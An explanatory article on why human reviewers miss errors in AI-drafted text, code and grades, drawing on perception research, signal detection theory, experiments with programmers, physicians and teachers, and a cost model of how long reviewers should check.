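# Designing human review of AI outputs so that errors are not overlooked

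## How reviewers overlook errors that are in plain view

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system writes, decides or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, law firms and software teams rely on it. Designing the review means deciding which outputs reach the reviewer, what the screen shows, whether a second person looks, and how to tell whether the check works. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-makers to AI reviewers, who accept, reject or revise a model's diagnosis or draft message. This depends on people reviewing well and consistently, which the agency warns they do not always do.

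Suppose a physician opens an AI-drafted letter to a patient. The letter is courteous, well organised and right about the diagnosis, but its third paragraph gives a dose of 50 mg, while the medication list in the next window gives 5 mg. The physician reads to the end, changes the greeting and approves the letter. The mistake was visible throughout, and it is now an escaped error, one that passes review and reaches use. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites a court filing that contained non-existent precedents. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted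 patient messages.

The physician may never have looked at the third paragraph, may have read "50 mg" without recognising it as wrong, or may have noticed the high dose and let it stand, supposing that the AI had read a newer prescription. Radiologists call these search, recognition and decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) summarises this scheme, which goes back to eye-tracking work by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody in 1978. In a search error, the reader's gaze never lands on the lesion. In a recognition error, it rests there for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader looks at the lesion at length but still does not report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three in roughly equal shares. A long gaze does not show what the reader was thinking, though, so "decision error" covers both readers who suspected something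 and dismissed it and readers who suspected nothing.

These failures need different remedies. Highlighting the third paragraph helps a reviewer who would have skipped it, but does little for one who has seen the dose and trusts the machine. Similar stages appear when programmers review AI-written code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers who confidently approved an agent's silent defects (errors that trigger no visible failure) had made only generic checks, had produced no evidence that could expose the defect, or had misread such evidence.

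### Attention on something else

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attention is on another task. In its best-known medical demonstration, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of chest CT images for lung nodules, and placed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, across five slices of one stack. Wolfe recounts that only four of the 24 reported it. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it but failed to recognize it. Wolfe's explanation is that attention set for small, round, white nodules tends to filter out something large, irregular and black like the gorilla.

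Because a gorilla has no clinical meaning, Williams and colleagues used clinically relevant findings instead. Of 50 radiologists screening for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would see it.

It is still unclear how often inattentional blindness causes real medical errors. In 2024, psychologists reviewed the 14 medical papers on the subject against three strict criteria: the object must be wholly unexpected, people must be able to do their assigned task without noticing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. Most of the papers failed at least one. Some showed surgeons two odd objects at once, such as a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, so anyone who spotted one had reason to look for more. Others used findings that radiologists know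 they should watch for, a weakness the breast-mass experiment shares. Several did not say what counted as noticing. The papers show that clinicians miss important things in plain view, but most do not establish that the cause was inattentional blindness rather than divided attention or some other mechanism.

Whether a missed error counts as inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else, affects which remedy is likely to work. When people know that a target might appear, tests of attention predict to some extent who will find it, so an employer could select or train for the skill. For wholly unexpected objects, a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little connection between cognitive ability and noticing. Hiring more attentive people would then achieve little, and adding a second person with a different task might achieve more. Reviewers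 whose job is to find mistakes in AI drafts expect some mistakes, so many of the errors they miss will not meet the strict definition. The term fits best when the error lies outside what the reviewer is checking, such as another patient's name in a letter that a physician is reading to check the doses.

Finding one target in an image can also make a reader less likely to report another. Radiologists have called this "satisfaction of search" since the 1960s, on the theory that the first find satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. Wolfe notes that Berbaum and colleagues showed this theory to be wrong as a general explanation. Readers do quit early in some cases, which produces search errors. In others, the first target takes up mental resources that would have helped with the next one, or steers attention toward things that resemble it. For example, people who have found a light-coloured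 letter T become less likely to find a dark one. The physician who corrected the greeting may have been in this position. Experiments on drafts would be needed to show whether fixing a small slip in an AI draft makes a reviewer more likely to miss a larger one, because the image studies did not test this.

### Catch rate, false alarms and where the reviewer sets the bar

In an invented example, an organisation's AI system writes 1,000 drafts a day, 10 of which contain a serious error. The prevalence, meaning the share of reviewed items that contain an error, is 1%. One reviewer reads all the drafts and catches 7 of the 10 errors, a catch rate of 70%. The other three escape each day, which adds up to 750 over 250 working days. Prevalence this low is realistic for some uses. *Flow-by-Flow* cites AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, rates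 low enough that a reviewer checking one item at a time can overlook the errors even as they add up.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right about 990 of them, or 99%. A reviewer who catches seven of the errors and flags no correct drafts is right about 997. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, although the first reviewer catches 0% of the errors and the second catches 70%.

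Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart and how readily they say "yes".

| Term | Meaning for a reviewer | In visual search, when targets become rare |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (hit rate) | Share of real errors that the reviewer detects | Falls |
| False alarm | A correct output that the reviewer treats as wrong | Usually becomes less frequent |
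| Sensitivity (d′) | How well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from correct ones | Shows no consistent change |
| Decision criterion (c) | How much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging | Rises |

If H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards judging outputs correct. A reviewer can always catch more errors by flagging outputs more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the reviewer has to become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, which d′ measures. This measure is often called "sensitivity", but in medical writing, as Wolfe points out, that word usually means the catch rate itself.

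### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect in an experiment where participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays held one, 16% when 10% of the displays did, and 30% when 1% did. They could look for as long as they liked, yet at 1% prevalence they were much quicker to answer that no tool was there.

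According to the leading explanation, which Kunar (2022) sets out in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say "present". A competing explanation, that people press the "absent" key out of habit, accounts for only some of the misses, because the effect remains when researchers remove those slips. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to targets that people never inspected, which is consistent with stopping early. Yet people also fail to recognise rare targets that they look at directly, as Collins and Schmidt (2026) note in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*. Rarity therefore contributes to all three kinds of failure, so its effects are hard to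 fix with a single change to the screen.

The chance of missing a target apparently depends on how rare that particular kind of target is, not only on how rare targets are overall. In a screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who corrects clumsy phrasing in every tenth draft could still be likely to miss a wrong dose that appears in one draft in a thousand.

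*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals at work miss more targets when targets are rare, as students searching for tools do. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session where half had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one. The false alarm rate was 27% at high prevalence and 20% at low prevalence, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically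 significant.

The comparison is strong because the cancers were identical, but as the paper acknowledges, the clinic and laboratory differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Applying the formulas above to the published rates shows roughly what changed. The criterion rises from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, as rarity should cause it to do. Sensitivity also drops, from about 1.8 to 1.4. This drop may reflect the clinical setting, or only the pooling of 14 readers into one, and it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to rarity.

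In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large average shift in the criterion, of 1.8 standard deviations, and a small average change in sensitivity that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The exact size of the criterion shift is somewhat uncertain, because the larger and more precise studies tended to find smaller shifts, a pattern that publication bias can produce.

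People shifted considerably more toward reporting nothing in experiments that told them after every trial whether they had been right than in experiments that gave no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect anything. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory figures may therefore overstate the effect in many applied settings, because radiologists and baggage screeners rarely get such prompt feedback. People who approve AI drafts rarely get it either. Feedback can also make people readier to report rare targets, as it did after a burst of practice in which targets were frequent and every answer got feedback. Planting known errors in a review queue is a related idea.

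### Long sessions and trusted machines

The rarity of errors affects a reviewer from the start of a session, while the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on a monitoring task, builds up as the session continues. Mackworth demonstrated the decrement in 1948 with brief signals that observers had to catch as they occurred (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). It typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, and it comes earlier when the task is harder.

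Psychologists disagree about what declines. A tired observer might become less able to recognise a signal, or might recognise signals as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is closer to a decision error. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that favours the second explanation and attributes the change to motivation and effort. The timings are at best a loose guide for someone reading drafts, because Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by looking away for a moment, whereas a wrong dose stays on the page until the reviewer moves on. AHRQ uses the same term for something slightly different, the loss of watchfulness that sets in when an AI model seldom errs. That loss could develop over months of good results as well as over one long afternoon.

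Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to a search error, as when a physician never opens the medication list because the letter presumably came from it, or to a decision error, as when a physician sees both numbers and accepts the one in the letter. The idea comes from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident prose strengthens the bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

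### From images to text and code

Most of the experiments above used pictures, but much AI review consists of reading. There is some evidence that people also miss things in plain view when they read. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe the abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place line between two sentences about bones. Some physicians saw a normal eye examination there, and others saw a quotation from *Doctor Who*. Of the 44 who got the quotation, 33 marked it, compared with 10 of the 46 who got the eye examination. People who knew to look for the inserted text found it easily.

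The contrast between the two lines is useful for AI review because a language model's mistakes tend to resemble the eye examination line, which uses the right vocabulary in the wrong place. The experiment probably undercounts the physicians who noticed an odd sentence, since the researchers never asked about this directly and some physicians may have thought it not worth mentioning. Only one participant wrote that they would contact the radiology department about the sentence.

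A tumour is somewhere in the scan, but an error in text may be impossible to detect from the text alone. A physician can catch a wrong dose in a letter only by comparing it with the medication list, however closely they read the letter. An omission has no location in the draft, and a defect in code may appear only when someone runs the program on an unusual input. For much AI output, then, "never looked at" has to include sources the reviewer did not open and tests the reviewer did not run, and an eye tracker pointed at the draft would not record either.

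The effect of rarity may even reverse in a different task. Judging whether a sentence is acceptable is in some ways more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which participants got no feedback and, as one category became rarer, widened it to flag items they would earlier have let pass. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed their usual bias towards "nothing there" but did not reliably reverse it. The 70% catch rate in the example of 1,000 drafts matches what people achieve with pictures at 1% prevalence. Reviewers of AI text who seldom learn how their earlier approvals turned out might do worse because the errors are harder to see, or might lean less towards approval than the picture studies suggest.

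## How many AI errors reviewers catch

In experiments, reviewers of AI outputs have caught a smaller share of errors than the 70% in the worked example. Programmers repaired 39% of the silent defects in code from an AI agent, and physicians corrected about a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A much larger experiment measured how far teachers correct a wrong grade when they can easily work out the right one. In all three experiments, the researchers chose the errors, so they could tell exactly which ones went uncorrected.

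### Silent defects in AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks. In each task, the programmer asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code directly into the file. The programmer could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and run prewritten checks whose contents they could not see. Nobody could finish a task until the checks passed. The researchers had explained at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality.

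Each programmer was due to receive correct code twice, code with a silent defect twice, and code with a visible failure twice. Code with a visible failure failed the checks and came with a comment explaining what was wrong, while code with a silent defect passed them. In a billing task, for example, the silently defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two classes in the same room if one began just as the other ended, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

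The programmers repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the billing code, and one of 12 fixed the timetable code. The 39% is an average over six bugs, so a different six could have produced a very different figure.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each programmer got.

| Outcome | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
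| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

The 39% counts repairs. If the four defects that programmers recognised but failed to repair are included, the catch rate rises to 45%.

Few of the misses came from doing nothing, as the programmer did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Often, though, they reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. A programmer could expose the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would seem just as thorough but would not reveal the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

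Surveys about checking call for caution, because how often people check doesn't show how many errors they catch. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. Almost all the programmers could have said the same, and they still left most of the silent defects in place.

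### Confidence, time and other signs of a miss

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when the defect had been repaired and 4.12 when it had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

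Differences this small are of little practical use. If a software team had asked for the same confidence rating and sent every approval rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer, that reviewer would, on these results, have seen only nine of the 43 faulty programs. Confidence also did not match how hard the defects were to catch. It averaged 4.08 on the timetable task, which all but one programmer got wrong, and was lowest on a task that half of them got right.

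Ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen programmers repaired one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they repaired. They gave the rating at the end of the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel thorough.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs, so the difference does not show that a longer review would have found more. Slower tasks also did not consistently have higher catch rates. Programmers made one repair in the timetable task, which took 8.7 minutes on average, and nine in the billing task, which took 6.1 minutes.

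Programmers who repaired a defect also spent more of their time not typing than those who failed (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart and breathing measurements did not reliably predict whether a programmer would succeed.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure seems to make people more careful for a short while. Programmers repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

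The samples are very small. The 24 tasks came from 12 programmers and the 11 tasks from only six, and two more repairs in the smaller group would have raised its rate from 9% to 27%. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Across all task orders, the repair rate was roughly 40% whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. If the effect is real, it is brief, and a reviewer who has just rejected an obviously bad output may be back to normal after one good output.

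A broader improvement came between the two rounds, after the researchers showed each programmer how their solutions to the first three tasks had fared. The repair rate rose from 28% to 51%. The programmers did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements, and the programmers recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the gain. One participant who had failed a task said that the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

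### Errors in drafted patient messages

Biro and colleagues published their study of physicians in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise. Four drafts contained a planted error:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
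- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

In a study of AI replies to patient portal messages, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by two of the researchers, Biro and Ratwani, puts the overall share of missed errors at about two-thirds. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

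Only five physicians (25%) noticed the missing warning about ketoacidosis. No more than seven physicians caught any one error, and the overall catch rate was about a third, so close to seven (35%) must have caught each of the other three errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* groups the same results by type of error and reports that physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates.

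Biro and Ratwani remark that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. This is plausible, but the message experiment was too small to settle it. With 20 physicians, a catch rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 47%, and each type of error had at most a few examples. Omissions are common in some AI-written documents. In a separate test, Ratwani, Biro and their colleagues found 127 errors in 44 draft notes that AI tools had made from scripted consultations, and omissions were the most frequent kind.

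Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per error must have changed something else in the draft and left the error in, roughly as the physician in the opening example did with the greeting. An organisation that treats edited drafts as checked would have counted these reviews as successes.

Even so, Medical Economics reports that 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These opinions were about the drafts in general, so they are not directly comparable with the programmers' confidence in each piece of code, but they would have been no more useful as a warning of errors.

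Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations drawn from earlier research on human error, including automation bias and the tendency to read a draft as confirming what one already believes. To find out how much the AI draft contributed, one would also need to know how many of the same physicians would have thought of ketoacidosis without a draft.

Errors were far more common in both experiments than in the worked example, where prevalence was 1%. Four of the 18 patient messages (22%) contained an error, as did two-thirds of the programs when the agent first delivered them. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text and code as it does to images, reviewers could catch an even smaller share of errors in daily work. But the replies to patients were simulated, and physicians may read more carefully when a patient's health depends on the reply.

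### Wrong grades with an AI label

In the experiment with teachers, finding the error took almost no skill. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, with a list marking each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

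Each teacher then gave a grade of their own. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who restored the 8 had a gap of 0.

When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it supposedly came from an AI system. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, and estimates the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

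When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result alone does not show that the label made no difference. Goulas and colleagues found better evidence of a contrast in a combined analysis, where the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

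Most of the teachers' failure to correct the grade had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh 5 still ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points to that gap. Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the error was lenient than when it was harsh, whether the grade was attributed to AI or to a colleague.

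People defer to a harsh AI system because "when it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In the paper's analysis, the teachers' view of the grader's ability accounts for about 73% of the effect in the harsh case, and their view of its responsibility accounts for about 47%. The figures total more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately and the two views overlap.

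This explanation is tentative. The teachers rated the grader after giving their own grade, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers considered the supposed human more able than the supposed AI in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students at all, but it seems clear that this distrust did not make them more vigilant, as Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

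### Missing an error, accepting it and correcting it too little

A teacher could leave the harsh grade too low in at least three ways. One teacher might never add up the marked answers and so miss the error. Another might work out that the student deserved an 8 but let the AI system's 5 stand, assuming there was a good reason for it. A third might start from the 5 and move up only to a 6 or 7, an effect psychologists call anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it.

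An average gap of about 1.4 points would result if nearly half of the teachers left the 5 alone and the rest gave an 8, or if every teacher gave about 6.6, so the average does not distinguish between these cases. The design does isolate the effect of the label, because the student's work and the marked list were the same for both groups.

A teacher who misses the error needs a reason to look at the list. One who notices it but accepts the grade anyway may need clear authority to overrule the system, or may do better without knowing where the grade came from. For a teacher who corrects the grade too little, the obvious measure is to ask for their own grade before showing them the 5. Telling all three that AI makes mistakes would probably achieve little. Megalokonomou similarly says that training needs to teach people how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong.

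In 34 of the 43 tasks that the programmers left unrepaired, they never ran a test or asked a question that could have exposed the defect. A better idea of what to test would have helped them. In another five, they produced the right evidence but misread it, and they needed help with interpretation, such as a statement of the expected result next to the actual one. In the remaining four, they already knew about the defect, so pointing it out would not have helped.

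It is harder to tell why the physicians missed errors. A physician who sent outdated vaccination advice may have skimmed past it, not known that it had changed or deferred to the system, and the reply would look the same in each case. Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical sections such as medication names. This could help physicians notice the misspelt drug, but not advice that they do not know is outdated or the missing warning about ketoacidosis.

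### Whether expertise helps

Subject knowledge helped the programmers. Self-described beginners in Python repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. The trend is statistically significant, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced programmers left 43% of the defects unrepaired, and the practicing physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in a task that is part of their ordinary work.

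Programmers who often delegated multi-step work to AI agents were not measurably better at finding silent defects than those who seldom did. Less skilled programmers were also not correspondingly less confident. Dissanayake and colleagues consider this a particular risk with coding agents, which let people produce programs they could not have written and cannot properly evaluate.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 but no detectable effect on older ones. The same difference appeared between teachers with a postgraduate degree and those with only a bachelor's degree, between humanities teachers and science and mathematics teachers, and between teachers who considered themselves good with technology and those less at ease with it. Monash Business School describes the younger and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

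A significant effect in one age group of teachers and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison also measures how much the word "algorithm" changed each group's grades, so younger teachers could have reacted more strongly to it and still graded as fairly as their older colleagues. The programmers' results give organisations some reason to choose reviewers who know the subject well, but none of the three experiments gives a reason to treat familiarity with AI as a substitute.

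## How much checking reviewers have time and reason to do

Even a reviewer who knows the subject well can miss errors by stopping too soon. An organisation can influence when reviewers stop through factors such as how many drafts it assigns in a day, how long an error takes to find, and what reviewers gain or lose by being careful.

### How the chance of finding an error grows with time

Suppose a draft contains one error and the reviewer searches steadily, with no idea where it is. Let κ (kappa) be the average number of minutes it takes to find the error. As long as the error has not turned up, the chance of finding it in the next moment stays the same: in a short interval of dt minutes, it is dt/κ. The chance that the error is still undiscovered therefore shrinks by the same fraction in every interval, and after V minutes it is exp(−V/κ). The chance of having found the error is the remainder:

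s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each extra five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, so it adds less than the five minutes before. The formula goes back to Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy on search.

The simple formula describes human inspectors fairly well, at least with images. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger analysed how 416 airport screeners judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. A nearly exponential curve fitted the results closely (r² averaged about 0.8). Unlike in the simple formula, each screener spent part of the time on something other than searching, and detection levelled off, so more time would not have found every bomb. Screeners who had completed a computer training programme found bombs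 faster than the others (5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1) and were much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones.

The levelling-off matters for AI drafts because a physician who does not know that vaccination advice has changed will not find the mistake by rereading the letter for an hour. The formula applies best to errors that the reviewer would recognise on seeing them.

### When checking is worth the time

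Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this formula to work out how long a reviewer should check. The calculation needs four more quantities, with all costs in minutes:

- q is the share of drafts that contain an error (the prevalence).
- V is the time the reviewer spends checking each draft.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds.
- c is the time it takes to deal with an error that escapes, whoever has to do it. (It has nothing to do with the decision criterion c of signal detection theory.)

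The expected cost of a draft is then

V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

One more minute of checking costs one minute. At the start of the check, that minute turns up an error with a probability of about q/κ, and finding the error saves c − R minutes, because the organisation pays for a repair instead of an escape. Checking is worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. The break-even error rate is therefore

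q† = κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves if the AI's error rate is below 5/590, or about 0.85%. An organisation would need several hundred clean audits to be confident that the rate was that low.

If the AI makes errors more often, the reviewer should continue until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to the break-even rate. That takes κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. With the numbers in the example, the formula gives these results:

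| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach use until its error rate falls below 0.85%, because reviewers check less as the system improves. At a 1% error rate, the optimal check takes about 50 seconds and catches only 15% of errors. A low catch rate can therefore reflect a sensible use of time, and not only inattention. Catching 70% of errors at the same error rate takes six minutes per draft, which is worthwhile only if an escaped error causes a loss of about 28 hours.

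Making errors easier to find has a different effect from making them rarer. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the break-even rate and the number of escaped errors both halve. With errors in 10% of drafts, the best checking time also falls, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

A reviewer can follow this rule perfectly and still check too little, because the rule depends on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer thinks only 1% do. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and, having found fewer errors, also spends less time on repairs. In total, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft and looks very productive.

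Meanwhile, the share of drafts with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. Each escaped error takes 600 minutes, so the increase adds an average of about 46 minutes per draft. The organisation saves 12 minutes per draft, so its net loss is about 33.5 minutes.

The loss is this large only if the true error rate is above 8.5%, ten times the break-even rate. If 2% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer believes only 0.2% do, the reviewer does not check at all, and the loss is about 2.5 minutes. A reviewer who trusts the AI too little and overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per draft in this example, which is still less than the large loss above. It is therefore safer to overestimate the error rate when it is uncertain and a missed error would have serious consequences.

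These figures rest on strong assumptions: each draft contains at most one error that matters, the search follows the exponential curve, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer fixes the checking time in advance. Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who thinks the AI is more reliable will spend the same time or less checking and let through at least as many errors. But the exact losses and the result that escaped errors stay at 0.85% depend on the curve.

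Lijo tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer, not a human one. A Claude model checked AI-drafted financial briefs against company filings, using a tool that showed one line at a time. Checking every figure in a brief took nine lookups. Lijo told the model to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours of later work. In fact, 30% of the drafts contained an error, and when the model was told this, it let no errors through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. On those figures, the misinformed reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

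In 96% of reviews where the AI reviewer had the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or everything, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula prescribes. Its instructions also included the costs, which human reviewers' instructions seldom do.

There is less evidence that people weigh costs in this way. Industrial engineers have long balanced inspection time against the cost of errors, as in *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992). To test whether inspectors do the same, Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards and varied the costs and the share of faulty boards. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which was the best policy under the researchers' economic model. Yet when they were looking for a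 single fault, only its type affected how long they searched. Ten students are too few to rule out a modest response to costs, but a manager should not assume that reviewers will slow down just because missed errors have become more expensive.

### Why vigilance becomes more expensive

The break-even formula counts every minute lost to an escaped error, but the reviewer may lose only some of those minutes. If the organisation loses 600 minutes and the reviewer only 60, the reviewer's own break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%. A self-interested reviewer would then not check an AI system that was wrong 9% of the time, although the organisation would want about 12 minutes of checking per draft. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a similar result for workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking.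 Even fully rational workers with no automation bias may check less than their institution wants. A small difference in checking skill can also determine whether a worker checks at all.

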